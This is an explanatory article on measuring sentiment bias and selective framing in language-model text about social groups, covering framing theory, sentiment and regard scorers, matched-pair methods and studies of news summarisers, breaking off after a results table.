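# Sentiment bias and selective framing in generated text about social groups

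## Two ways a text can be biased about a group

A text can treat one social group differently from another through the tone of its words, which is called sentiment bias, or through its choice of facts, which is called selective framing. Media scholars studied both in the news long before computers wrote prose, and both now matter for large language models, which power chatbots and automatic summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes how care services in Britain and the United States use these models to condense long case notes, and a busy social worker may read only the short version.

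An invented record shows the difference:

> Mrs Hale is 84 and lives alone in a first-floor flat. She walks with a frame and cannot get into the bath without help. She fell twice in March, and after the second fall she lay on the kitchen floor for nine hours. Her daughter visits on Sundays. Mrs Hale likes the radio and wants to stay in her flat.

A neutral summary might read:

> Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone, walks with a frame and cannot get into the bath without help. She fell twice in March and once lay on the floor for nine hours. She wants to stay in her flat.

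Another summary keeps those facts and changes the words:

> Mrs Hale, a frail and stubborn 84-year-old, lives alone, hobbles about on a frame and cannot even get into the bath without help. She fell twice in March and once lay helpless on the floor for nine hours, yet she refuses to leave her flat.

And here is one as calm as the neutral version:

> Mrs Hale, 84, lives alone, walks with a frame and cannot get into the bath without help. Her daughter visits on Sundays. Mrs Hale likes the radio and wants to stay in her flat.

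This last summary contains nothing false or unkind, but it leaves out the falls, which matter most to anyone deciding whether Mrs Hale needs an alarm or a night visit.

Bias about a group is a pattern, so a single summary of one woman's record cannot show it. *Sentiment bias* is a systematic difference in how positive or negative the wording is when a text concerns one group and not another. A model would show it if it tended to write "frail and stubborn" summaries for women and neutral ones for men with the same needs. *Selective framing* is a systematic difference in which facts, themes or people a text includes, stresses or omits, depending on the group concerned. A model would show this if it tended to leave falls out of women's summaries and keep them in men's. A model can show both biases at once, and the two can disadvantage different groups.

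Researchers often measure tone with a *sentiment score*, a number from a word list or trained classifier that rates how positive or negative a text sounds. A word list would lower the score of a text that calls Mrs Hale "frail" and "helpless". It would probably give the summary that replaces the falls with the radio a higher score than the neutral one, so the least useful summary could get the best score. A related measure, *regard*, is a classifier score for how favourably a text presents a person or group, rather than how pleasant its words are. "She bore two terrible falls with great courage" has grim words but presents its subject very favourably.

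### Selection, baselines and matched pairs

Every summary leaves things out. The neutral summary of Mrs Hale's record omits her daughter's visits, and few readers would object, though someone arranging weekend care might. An omission can therefore be evidence of bias only after we decide what the text should have included. Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about newspapers in *You Are What You Read*, a study of Hindi political news. Editors have to choose which events to cover and which facts to report about each one, and this becomes a problem when ideological leaning drives the choice.

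The *baseline* is the text, distribution or standard against which a selection is judged to be skewed, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, describe two candidates. Liang and colleagues used the first in 2022, which is equal representation of all groups in the summaries. Steen and Markert prefer the second, which is that a summary should stay faithful to its source and not amplify any bias in it, because a summariser that represented the groups equally would have to misreport an article that didn't. They acknowledge that their standard accepts the source's own slant.

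Real sources have a slant. Steen and Markert found that 62% of the gendered words in one large collection of news articles, and 74% in another, were male. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family life. If a model's summaries about women focus on husbands and children, the model may only be reproducing what the journalists wrote.

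A *matched pair* removes that doubt. The two versions of a source text differ only in the group named, so differences in the output come from the model. For Mrs Hale, one would change "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he", and leave the frame, the bath and the nine hours alone. Many models vary their wording from one run to the next even on identical input, so researchers need a large number of pairs. The method is based on counterfactual fairness, a standard that Rickman takes from Kusner and colleagues. By this standard, a system treats a person fairly if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group and everything else stayed as it was. Some texts cannot be paired this way. Rickman, whose pairs came from London care records, excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because they would no longer describe a comparable situation with the pronouns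 changed.

Studies that compare summaries in this way often use the term *inclusion bias* when what a summary mentions depends on group membership. Steen and Markert apply the term to people, and ask whether a man and a woman of similar prominence in an article are equally likely to appear in the summary. Rickman applies it to topics, such as physical health. Both are forms of selective framing. *Hallucination* is a different fault, in which a summary contains something the source does not support. A claim that Mrs Hale has dementia, for example, could not come from selecting facts in her record.

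### Where the distinction comes from

News scholars have long argued that selection can slant a text without any loaded language. The most cited statement of this idea is by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Making a fact salient means making it more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which a writer can do by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. The writer uses the selected aspects together to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American foreign news used a "cold war" frame to present civil wars as problems, blame communist rebels for them and recommend American support for the other side.

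In this account, what a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War, American news presented two options on Iraq, immediate war or sanctions with war probably later. Journalists reported facts and opinions on each side but hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reader who checked whether each side got a fair hearing would have found that it did, and would have missed the larger omission.

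Entman also criticized a common way of coding news texts, and his criticism applies directly to sentiment scores. Researchers often just added up the positive and negative statements and drew conclusions from the totals, treating every statement as equally prominent and influential. Entman thought this could misrepresent what most of the audience was taking in.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, divides framing into equivalency frames and emphasis frames. Equivalency frames put the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, typically with one version positive and the other negative, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. The classic demonstration is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When respondents were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and another offered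 a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain option. When a second group read the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, 78% chose the gamble.

An emphasis frame draws attention to some considerations and leaves others in the background. For example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or public safety. These are different concerns, and both are real.

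Sentiment bias roughly corresponds to equivalency framing, and selective framing to emphasis framing. The first match is loose because loaded words tend to add a claim. "Stubborn" means more than "wants to stay in her flat". Druckman concedes that the two kinds of framing can be hard to tell apart. In one old survey, 36% of Americans said that the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% when interviewers had first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The wording of the question was the same both times, which looks like equivalency, but the earlier question had made people think about even-handedness, and Druckman thinks emphasis is the better description.

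Some scholars would rather not call the emphasis kind framing at all. In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that Entman's definition is so loose that almost any difference between two messages counts as a difference in framing. They add that if the messages contain different facts, an experimenter cannot tell whether readers responded to the presentation or to better arguments. This is a serious objection to experiments on audiences, but a weaker one to the narrower job of describing a text, because one can check whether the falls are in the summary without any theory of how they affect a reader. It is still a useful warning about vocabulary, since a psychologist who writes "framing" may mean wording alone, which is close to the opposite of selective framing as defined above.

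### Counting the two kinds in real news

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) examines how common lexical bias and informational bias are in news articles. Its dataset, BASIL, contains 300 articles on 100 events from 2010 to 2019, with one article on each event from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post.

Lexical bias comes from a writer's choice of words, and an editor can usually remove it without changing what the sentence means. In one Fox report, the Republican politician Paul Ryan "stood his ground against a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws" and interruptions. Informational bias comes from content, when a tangential, speculative or background clause sways the reader's opinion of somebody in the story. When Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox added that several of them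 had used the occasion to collect supporters' email addresses. The same detail would be unremarkable in an article about how campaigns recruit.

For every event, two annotators read the three articles together without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked biased passages separately, then met to agree on a final set of 1,727 spans. Of these, 1,249 (72.3%) are informational and 478 (27.7%) are lexical. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously try to avoid biased language but can still let in slanted content, either on purpose or through negligence. Almost half of the informational bias (48.7%) was in quotations, which let a reporter include an opinion without stating it as their own.

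The annotators often disagreed about which passages were biased. Fan and colleagues measured the overlap between the two annotators' marked spans with an F1 score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. It was only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. Overlap with the final version was higher, at 0.70 and 0.56, but some increase was to be expected because the same annotators had settled that version together. Where their spans did overlap, they mostly agreed on whom the bias concerned and whether it was favourable (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 and 0.84). Evidently, people could tell which way a slanted passage leaned more easily than they could agree that it was slanted. The 72 to 28 split is therefore weak evidence for any exact ratio, though it is still good evidence that informational bias is common.

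The annotators repeatedly disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or a biasing aside. They settled this by checking the other two articles on the event. If another outlet had included the same information, it probably belonged to the story. This rule is sensible, but it misses a fact that all three outlets leave out. BASIL also can't record omissions, because annotators mark passages and a missing fact has no passage to mark. In the calm summary of Mrs Hale's record, they might mark the radio but record nothing about the omitted falls.

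Fan and colleagues also tested whether software could find the marked passages. A polarity word list, like those behind many sentiment scores, recovered 0.17% of the lexically biased words. They ran the list only on lexical bias, the kind such lists are suited to find, so the result doesn't show how it would do on informational bias. A trained language model, tested on both kinds, did better. When picking out whole sentences, it scored higher on informational bias (an F1 of 43 out of 100) than on lexical bias (31), but when locating the exact words, it scored higher on lexical bias (26) than on informational bias (19).

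More recent work by Trivedi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though its argument has some gaps. They had annotators label 448 Hindi articles, then compared the articles on Yule's K, a measure of vocabulary richness. Articles with selection, framing or omission bias did not differ detectably from those without it. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the language of such articles is statistically indistinguishable from that of neutral reporting. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because Yule's K counts repetitions and ignores meaning, so a text full of insults could score the same as a polite one. Their remark on omission is better supported, since a reader usually has to know about the event from another source to see that an article has left out something important.

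Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, trained four bias detectors on a corpus labeled for biased word choice, then tested them on BASIL. All four scored 15 to 21 percentage points lower on BASIL, with the best falling from 0.85 to 0.70. This drop would be expected if skill at spotting loaded words helped little in detecting slanted content. But the two corpora also cover different events and mark bias in units of different size, and Fahs and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate these causes. For practical monitoring, Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, list selection and tone as separate categories of media bias and advise against relying on any single score.

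### Between tone and selection

Some differences have features of both forms. *Linguistic bias* is the use of different wording for the same fact depending on the group. For example, a summary might say that Mr Hale is "unable to bathe alone" and another that Mrs Hale "requires assistance with bathing". Both mention bathing, so a count of topics would show no difference. Neither phrase is rude, and hers is if anything gentler. But "unable" states a limit, while "requires assistance" could also describe somebody who needs a steadying hand, so a reader deciding how much help each of them gets learns less about her. The difference is in the wording, as in sentiment bias, but it has the effect of an omission because it partly obscures how severe her need is.

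Rickman uses Gallegos and colleagues' distinction between representational harm, which includes unfair differences in the language used about groups, and allocational harm, which occurs when bias affects what people receive. A care summary can cause both, since a woman whose needs sound milder may get fewer hours of help.

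## Measuring bias in tone

To test a model for sentiment bias, a researcher writes prompts that differ only in the group named and has the model generate many texts from each. A scorer then rates the sentiment of every text, and the researcher compares the ratings between groups. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, developed a version of this procedure that later studies have reused. They wrote ten sentence openings for each of three attributes, occupation, country and first name, and filled them in with 29 occupations, 10 countries and 34 names. For example, "You are a designer, and you" became "You are an accountant, and you". The model continued each filled-in opening 1,000 times, producing 290,000 sentences for occupations alone.

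One gloomy sentence about an accountant could be chance, but a thousand sentences about accountants that were gloomier overall than a thousand about bakers probably wouldn't be. Huang and colleagues found this difference in text generated by GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Researchers can use existing prompt pairs instead of writing every pair themselves. *SCOPE* (2026) offers pairs developed from an older collection of 1,508 sentence pairs, which contrast stereotyped statements with their opposites on nine dimensions, including race, age and disability. Short prompts lack context, a weakness that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that treats designers and accountants differently in one-line continuations may or may not do so when it summarizes forty pages of case notes.

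### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a word list. For VADER, one of the best known, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms. Ten people rated each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 entries that had a nonzero average rating and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

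A few rules then adjust these values for context. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the exact arithmetic. "Very" adds 0.293 to the value of a positive word that follows it. "Not" multiplies the value by −0.74, so "not good" scores about −1.4. If a text contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

One of Hutto and Gilbert's examples, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible," is short enough to score by hand. Only "great" and "horrible" have sentiment values.

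- "Great" comes before "but", so it contributes 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55.
- "Horrible" comes after "but", so it contributes −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75.
- The total is −2.20.
- To keep the result between −1 and +1, the program divides the total by the square root of (total² + 15), which gives −2.20 / √19.84 = −0.49.

Whether −0.49 counts as negative depends on the cut-off. Hutto and Gilbert treated anything below −0.05 as negative. The tool's online guide, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, sets the cut-off at −0.5, which makes the same sentence neutral. A study that reports the share of "negative" texts about each group therefore has to state its cut-off. Word order also affects the score. "The service here is horrible, but the food is great" contains the same two facts but scores +0.66.

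A trained classifier learns to judge tone from many texts that people have labelled positive or negative, rather than from a list of words. Its developers adjust the model until its predictions match the labels. It can then estimate how positive a new text is, and it can pick up phrasing that no list contains. Huang and colleagues used a classifier built on BERT, an early Google language model, and trained on labelled film reviews. It correctly classified 92.7% of reviews held back from training, compared with 69.6% for a count of positive and negative words. They also measured how closely each method's ranking of 100 sentences generated by their own language model matched people's ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The BERT classifier scored 0.79, a commercial Google service 0.75 and the word count 0.67.

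Huang and colleagues still included a count of opinion words in their study. A classifier can learn unwanted associations from its training texts, such as between certain names and bad news, and nobody can find them by inspecting it line by line. A list of opinion words has no entry for "accountant" or "Libya", so those words don't affect the count.

Neither kind of scorer measures regard, which Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. Two popular sentiment tools rated the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral because none of its words expresses an opinion. In another of their examples, someone "was a pimp and her friend was happy", which has positive sentiment but negative regard.

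To build a regard classifier, Sheng and colleagues generated sentences from openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", then replaced the group with "XYZ" so that labellers could not tell which group each sentence was about. Three people labelled each sentence for both sentiment and regard. The rank correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.95 for sentences about a person's reputation but 0.70 for sentences about jobs, because the latter tend to have neutral wording even when the job carries a stigma. VADER's scores correlated less well with the regard labels, at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for jobs.

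The classifier was trained on only 212 sentences and was right on about 78% of a test set of 30, so its label for any single text is not very reliable. It is more useful for averages over hundreds of texts. Sheng and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate 500 samples per group for each type of opening. The gaps between groups in how often the text was negative were wider when measured by regard than by VADER, which suggests that sentiment scores had understated the bias. The text was more negative about women when the opening was about work, and more negative about men when it was about reputation.

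Labellers who can't see which group a sentence describes can miss stereotypes that sound positive. They would probably label "XYZ was a wonderful homemaker" as favourable, so a model that wrote it only about women would score well on regard.

### Comparing the scores

The obvious comparison is the difference in means:

$$D = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

Here $\bar{s}_A$ is the average score of the texts about group A, and $\bar{s}_B$ is the average for group B. A positive result means the wording about group A was more positive. The result is easy to interpret, but texts can treat two groups quite differently even when their average scores are the same.

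Suppose a model writes four summaries of Mr Hale's record and four of Mrs Hale's, and a classifier scores each from 0 to 1. All of his score 0.5, while hers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so $D$ is zero, even though his summaries are all even in tone and hers are either harsh or gushing.

Counting the summaries above a cut-off does not settle the matter. With a cut-off of 0.6, half of hers are positive and none of his. With a cut-off of 0.4, all of his are positive and only half of hers, so the apparent favourite has changed. Huang and colleagues avoid choosing by averaging the gap over every possible cut-off $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

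$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right| \, d\tau$$

This quantity is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. $P(S_A > \tau)$ is the share of texts about group A that score above the cut-off. For the Hales, the two shares differ by one half at every cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 and are equal everywhere else, so the distance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When both groups have the same number of texts, a quicker way to get the same answer is to sort each list of scores, pair them in order from lowest to highest, and average the gaps. Here every pair differs by 0.3.

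The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the absolute difference in means, and it also reflects differences in spread. But a distance of 0.3 does not show which of the Hales was described more favorably on average, or whether either was. The distance is also almost never exactly zero in practice, because even two batches of summaries of the same man's record would differ a little by chance. A distance between the two men is evidence of bias only if it is larger than that chance distance. A careful study therefore reports the difference in means, the Wasserstein distance, and the distance between two batches generated from the same prompt.

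For GPT-2, the distance between bakers and accountants was 0.13. Huang and colleagues score a whole test by averaging the distances over all pairs of groups and all openings. They also had people rate a small sample from one of their own models, with 50 continuations for each opening. In those ratings, designers and accountants were 0.333 apart, and "Libya is" and "Iceland is" were 0.291 apart, so the differences did not come only from the software. They are not necessarily unfair, because much true writing about Libya concerns a civil war, and a model that wrote about both countries in the same tone would have to leave that out. Huang and colleagues leave the standard of fairness to others, such as lawmakers or regulators.

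The method is still in use. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) compares several bias tests, including this one, which it applies with 300 prompts about gender and nationality.

### A study of model-written news

Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, used real journalism as the baseline. They collected 8,629 New York Times and Reuters articles published between December 2022 and April 2023 and asked seven language models to write a news article for each headline. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

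For the sentence-level test, Fang and colleagues classed each sentence as about women or men, depending on whether it had more female or male words, and scored it with TextBlob, an off-the-shelf sentiment tool whose scores range from −1 to +1. For each generated article, they averaged the scores of the sentences about women and compared this with the same average for the original article. They did the same for men, kept the larger of the two differences regardless of sign, and averaged these over all articles.

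| Model | Average difference from the original | Articles more negative about women than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.1483 | 42.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1701 | 51.3% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 0.1487 | 40.3% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.1416 | 41.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.1399 | 39.5% |
| Cohere | 0.1396 | 45.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.1549 | 48.9% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models show "notable discrimination" against women, but their figures on tone do not support this. The average difference ignores direction, so an article that is more positive about women than the original adds as much to it as one that is more negative. Some difference is also inevitable when a model is given only the headline and writes a much shorter article (ChatGPT's averaged 292 words, the originals 675). The last column does account for direction, giving the share of articles that were less positive about women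 than the originals, and only GPT-2 exceeds 50%. About 60% of ChatGPT's articles were at least as positive about women as the originals.

They also report that in the articles that were more negative about women, the score fell by between 0.12 and 0.18 on average. But they selected those articles because the score fell, so the average change had to be negative. They do not give the same calculation for men, which would have helped.

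The way they assigned sentences to men or women is also a problem. Their own example is a sentence about a book that exposes a novelist's "harsh treatment of some of the women in his life". The sentence has three male words and one female word, so its score counts towards men.

### Results on newer models

Later studies have found small gaps by gender and less consistent ones for other groups. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) covers four models released in 2024 and finds few notable differences in sentiment. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4o mini's texts about women scored 0.14 and its texts about men 0.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores hardly differed by gender. Results for age varied by model. Baby boomers got the highest median score of any age group from Claude and the lowest from Command R+.

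*From Minds to Models* (2026) reports larger gaps by race. Responses from three GPT models averaged 0.60 when the prompt concerned a European person and 0.27 when it concerned a Middle Eastern person, again on a scale from −1 to +1. Each average comes from only 42 of the 378 responses, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the gap is roughly 2.9 standard errors. This would be convincing for a comparison chosen in advance, but it is less so for the widest of 36 possible gaps between nine conditions. The control condition averaged 0.35, so the European score is further from the control than the Middle Eastern score is.

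*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) scores text from eleven versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models for sentiment and regard. On one of these measures, text about atheism scored between 0.72 and 1.02 below text about Christianity, while text about American actresses scored at most 0.07 above text about American actors. Wherever the study had both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, the gap for atheism was wider in the instruction-trained version.

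These prompts, however, come from BOLD, a collection of openings taken from Wikipedia, and are not matched pairs. An encyclopedia describes atheism largely in terms of rejection and absence, so the models may just be continuing in the tone they were given. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a correction that takes the probability that a model's text is negative in regard and subtracts the same probability for the original Wikipedia text. If both are equally negative, the result is zero. The correction treats Wikipedia's slant as acceptable, much as Steen and Markert's standard accepts the slant of a summary's source.

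### Bias in the scorer

A gap between two groups' scores can also come from the scorer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested for this with 8,640 simple sentences, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence about "my dad". A fair scorer should rate the two alike. They included the sentences in a 2018 competition for software that rates emotion in tweets, without telling the 50 teams what the sentences were for, and obtained results from 219 systems.

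Between 75% and 86% of the systems, depending on the task, consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. On the task closest to ordinary sentiment scoring, 22 of 36 systems rated sentences about women as more positive, 9 favoured men and 5 showed no consistent difference. The split by race was more lopsided. When sentences differed only in the name, 29 of the 36 systems gave more positive scores to those with names common among European Americans, such as Amanda or Adam, and 4 to those with names common among African Americans, such as Latisha or Darnell.

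Most of these differences were small. Among the systems with a consistent bias, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though changing a single word shifted one system's score by 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not establish the cause, but even a basic system trained only on the competition's tweets showed slight differences, so the training data was probably one source.

A sentiment scorer's bias of 0.03 matters a great deal here because the gaps that researchers look for in generated text are often no bigger, though it would hardly matter to a company sorting customer complaints. GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.03 between women and men is a smaller share of its scale than the average bias in these scorers, so a similar scorer could produce that gap from otherwise identical texts.

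Large language models have the same problem when researchers use them as scorers. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports that their ratings shifted even when the names were invented. The names rated most positively were mostly female, and those rated most negatively were largely non-Western, with "Vladimir" especially common. *Rating the Raters* (2026) finds that models' threshold for judging an online comment hateful often depended on which group the comment attacked. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a statistically significant shift. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most such shifts.

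Researchers can check the scorer for bias by scoring the matched inputs before any output. For Mrs Hale, a researcher would score her record and the "Mr Hale" version. Any gap between the two scores must come from the scorer. Over many records, a good scorer should show an average gap close to zero. Rickman rejected one scorer for the care-records study on these grounds. The check takes little effort, but it covers only the kind of text in the inputs. A scorer that passes on plain case notes might still give biased scores to a model's more colourful prose.

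Using several scorers gives some further protection. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) takes a majority vote among three classifiers, and the result matched human labels on 83.5% of 200 sentences. Voting cancels errors that the scorers make independently, but classifiers trained on similar text may share a bias. The 83.5% also doesn't show whether the errors fell evenly on all groups, which matters most for measuring bias.

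With a scorer that passes these checks, the method is fast and repeatable. Hutto and Gilbert report that VADER needs a fraction of a second to process a collection of texts that could take a more complex system hours, if that system also had to be trained. A fixed scorer gives the same text the same score every time, and anyone with the prompts can rerun the test. But Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that nobody should use a measure that fails to capture what it is meant to measure, however reliable it is. A sentiment score cannot reflect a fact that the text leaves out.

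Sentiment is, however, a good measure of openly hostile or demeaning wording. In Sheng and colleagues' sentences about reputation, which convey judgment mostly through adjectives, human labels for sentiment and regard were almost interchangeable. If a model habitually called women "frail and stubborn" and described men with the same needs in neutral terms, a few hundred matched records and a word list would probably be enough to reveal the bias.

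## Measuring selection with matched source texts

A researcher has to compare a summary with its source to find out what the summary left out. Steen and Markert made this comparison for people in the news.

Steen and Markert define three kinds of bias. *Inclusion bias* means that a person's apparent group affects how likely a summary is to mention that person. *Hallucination bias* means that the people a model invents belong to one group more often than another. If most of them are men, the summaries add coverage of men that wasn't in the source articles. *Representation bias* is any difference between summaries of similar content about different groups, whether in the facts chosen, in who seems important or in quality. It isn't always harmful, since summaries about men and women will use different pronouns. They included it to catch problems that the other two measures would miss.

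*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) also uses the terms inclusion and hallucination, applying them to whose views a summary of a political debate includes and whose positions it distorts.

### How a sexist summariser can look fair

The quickest test for inclusion bias is to count gendered words. Steen and Markert used a list that pairs words such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "aunt" and "uncle". They calculated what share of these words in a batch of summaries was female and what share was male, then compared the result with a reference distribution:

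$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_{\text{summaries}}(g) - P_{\text{reference}}(g)\right|$$

With two groups, this distance is the difference in either group's share. If 35% of the gendered words in the summaries are female, the summaries are 0.15 from an even split. If 35% of the gendered words in the source articles are also female, the summaries' distance from the source is zero.

The choice of reference matters a great deal, as Steen and Markert showed with four crude programs that copy whole sentences out of articles. One picks three sentences at random and another takes the first three. A third, which they call Topic, takes six sentences from an article about sport, one from an article about family and three from anything else, without looking at gender. The fourth, Sexist, takes three sentences from every article. It picks the ones with the most male words if the article is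 about sport and the ones with the most female words if it is about family. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the word count gave these scores:

| Program | Distance from an even split | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Judged against an even split, the openly sexist program, Sexist, looks almost perfectly fair and the random one looks biased, because the articles mention men more often to begin with. In the sport articles, only 14% of the gendered words were female, so Sexist had few female words to remove. It could add many in the family articles, which made up for the shortage elsewhere. Its summaries contained nearly equal numbers of male and female words, but the female words were mostly in stories about husbands and children.

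With the source as the reference, the random program and the one that copies the opening now score close to zero, as they should. But Topic still scores worse than Sexist, even though Topic ignores gender, because it writes more about sport and the sport articles are mostly about men. On a collection of BBC articles, the same two programs scored almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.04. A word count on ordinary news therefore can't reliably distinguish a biased summariser from one that just writes more about a male-dominated subject.

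Steen and Markert regard Topic's score as a false alarm because the link between sport and men comes from the source articles. That is debatable, since a news service that gave sport six times as much space as family life would reduce coverage of women whatever its reasons.

A summary's fairness can be judged by equal representation or by faithfulness to the source. The argument for equal representation is that someone who follows the news through automatic summaries will rarely read about women if the articles rarely mention them. The effect on that reader is the same whether the journalists or the model caused the shortage. The argument for faithfulness is that requiring equal representation risks misreporting. A summary of a men's football match can be half about women only if it gives prominence to people the article barely mentions or leaves out people who mattered. In fairness research,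 equal representation corresponds to equality of outcome, while faithfulness corresponds to equality of opportunity, meaning that a woman as prominent as a man in the article has the same chance of being in the summary.

A news service could aim for equal representation when it chooses which articles to summarise, and still hold each summary to its source. For testing a summariser on its own, faithfulness to the source seems the better standard, because it measures only what the summariser controls.

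### Rewriting the news

To separate the model's bias from the article's, Steen and Markert altered the articles. They started with newswire stories from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese agency Xinhua, in a collection where annotations already link each name to the pronouns that refer to it. This meant they didn't need software to make those links, and such software can have its own gender bias. They changed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and left surnames and everything else alone. They made 20 versions of each of 683 documents, or 13,660 altered inputs.

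The matched source texts come in two sets. In one, half the people in each version are men and half are women, so men and women compete for space in the same summary. In the other, everyone in a version has the same gender, which makes it easier to see whether a summary's content changes with gender.

Steen and Markert rejected two easier methods. Picking a balanced sample of real articles would require knowing in advance which biases to balance, and asking a language model to write the articles would introduce that model's biases.

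The alterations produce some odd phrases, such as "Chairman Diane Sasser". To see whether these mattered, Steen and Markert corrected them by hand in 100 articles and reran the tests. The corrections did not change how evenly the models included the men and women named in the articles. But with six of the seven models, the summaries of male and female versions became easier to tell apart, possibly because words such as "chairwoman" carried over into the summaries.

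### Scoring the summaries

The main measure is the entity inclusion score, where "entity" means a person. Let $p_A$ be the share of people from group A in the sources who also appear in the summaries, and $p_B$ the same share for group B, with A as the group that the summaries keep more often. The score is the odds ratio minus one:

$$\text{inclusion score} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)} - 1$$

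Suppose the summaries keep 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for men and 0.5/0.5 = 1.0 for women, so the score is 1.5/1.0 − 1 = 0.5. A score of zero means the summaries keep men and women at the same rate.

Steen and Markert chose odds so that they could compare models that name many people with models that name few. Odds also give the same size of bias whether one counts the people kept or the people left out. With a plain ratio of percentages, men in this example are 1.2 times as likely as women to be kept, while women are 1.25 times as likely as men to be left out. The odds ratio is 1.5 either way. Because the score doesn't show which group was kept more often, a study should also report the two percentages.

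The source text provides no baseline for invented people, so Steen and Markert return to measuring hallucination bias as the distance between the gender mix of those people and a 50:50 split. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every invented person is the same gender, and a score of 0.4 means that 90% are.

To measure representation bias, they use a score called *distinguishability*, which tests how well a program can guess from a summary whether the source was about men or women. The steps are:

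1. Replace every name with a placeholder and every pronoun with a neutral one, so that the obvious clues are gone.
2. Take one summary and calculate how similar it is, on average, to the other summaries of the same article with the same gender.
3. Do the same for the summaries of that article with the other gender.
4. Count the guess as correct if the summary is more similar to those of its own gender.
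5. Double the share of correct guesses and subtract one.

Guessing at random gives a score of about 0, and guessing perfectly gives 1. A score of 0.24 means the program was right 62% of the time. The similarity can be computed from shared words or from a numerical representation of meaning, and the two methods gave much the same results.

### What the seven models did

Steen and Markert tested BART and Pegasus, two purpose-built summarisers from about 2020. They used two versions of each, one trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other on XSum, the BBC collection. They also tested three sizes of Llama-2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. All are far behind current models, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people use today. The table gives the three gender scores (with distinguishability based on meaning) and the share of people named in the summaries whom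 the models invented.

| Model | Inclusion | Hallucination | Distinguishability | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 5% |
| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 51% |
| Pegasus, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Pegasus, XSum | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 34% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 1% |

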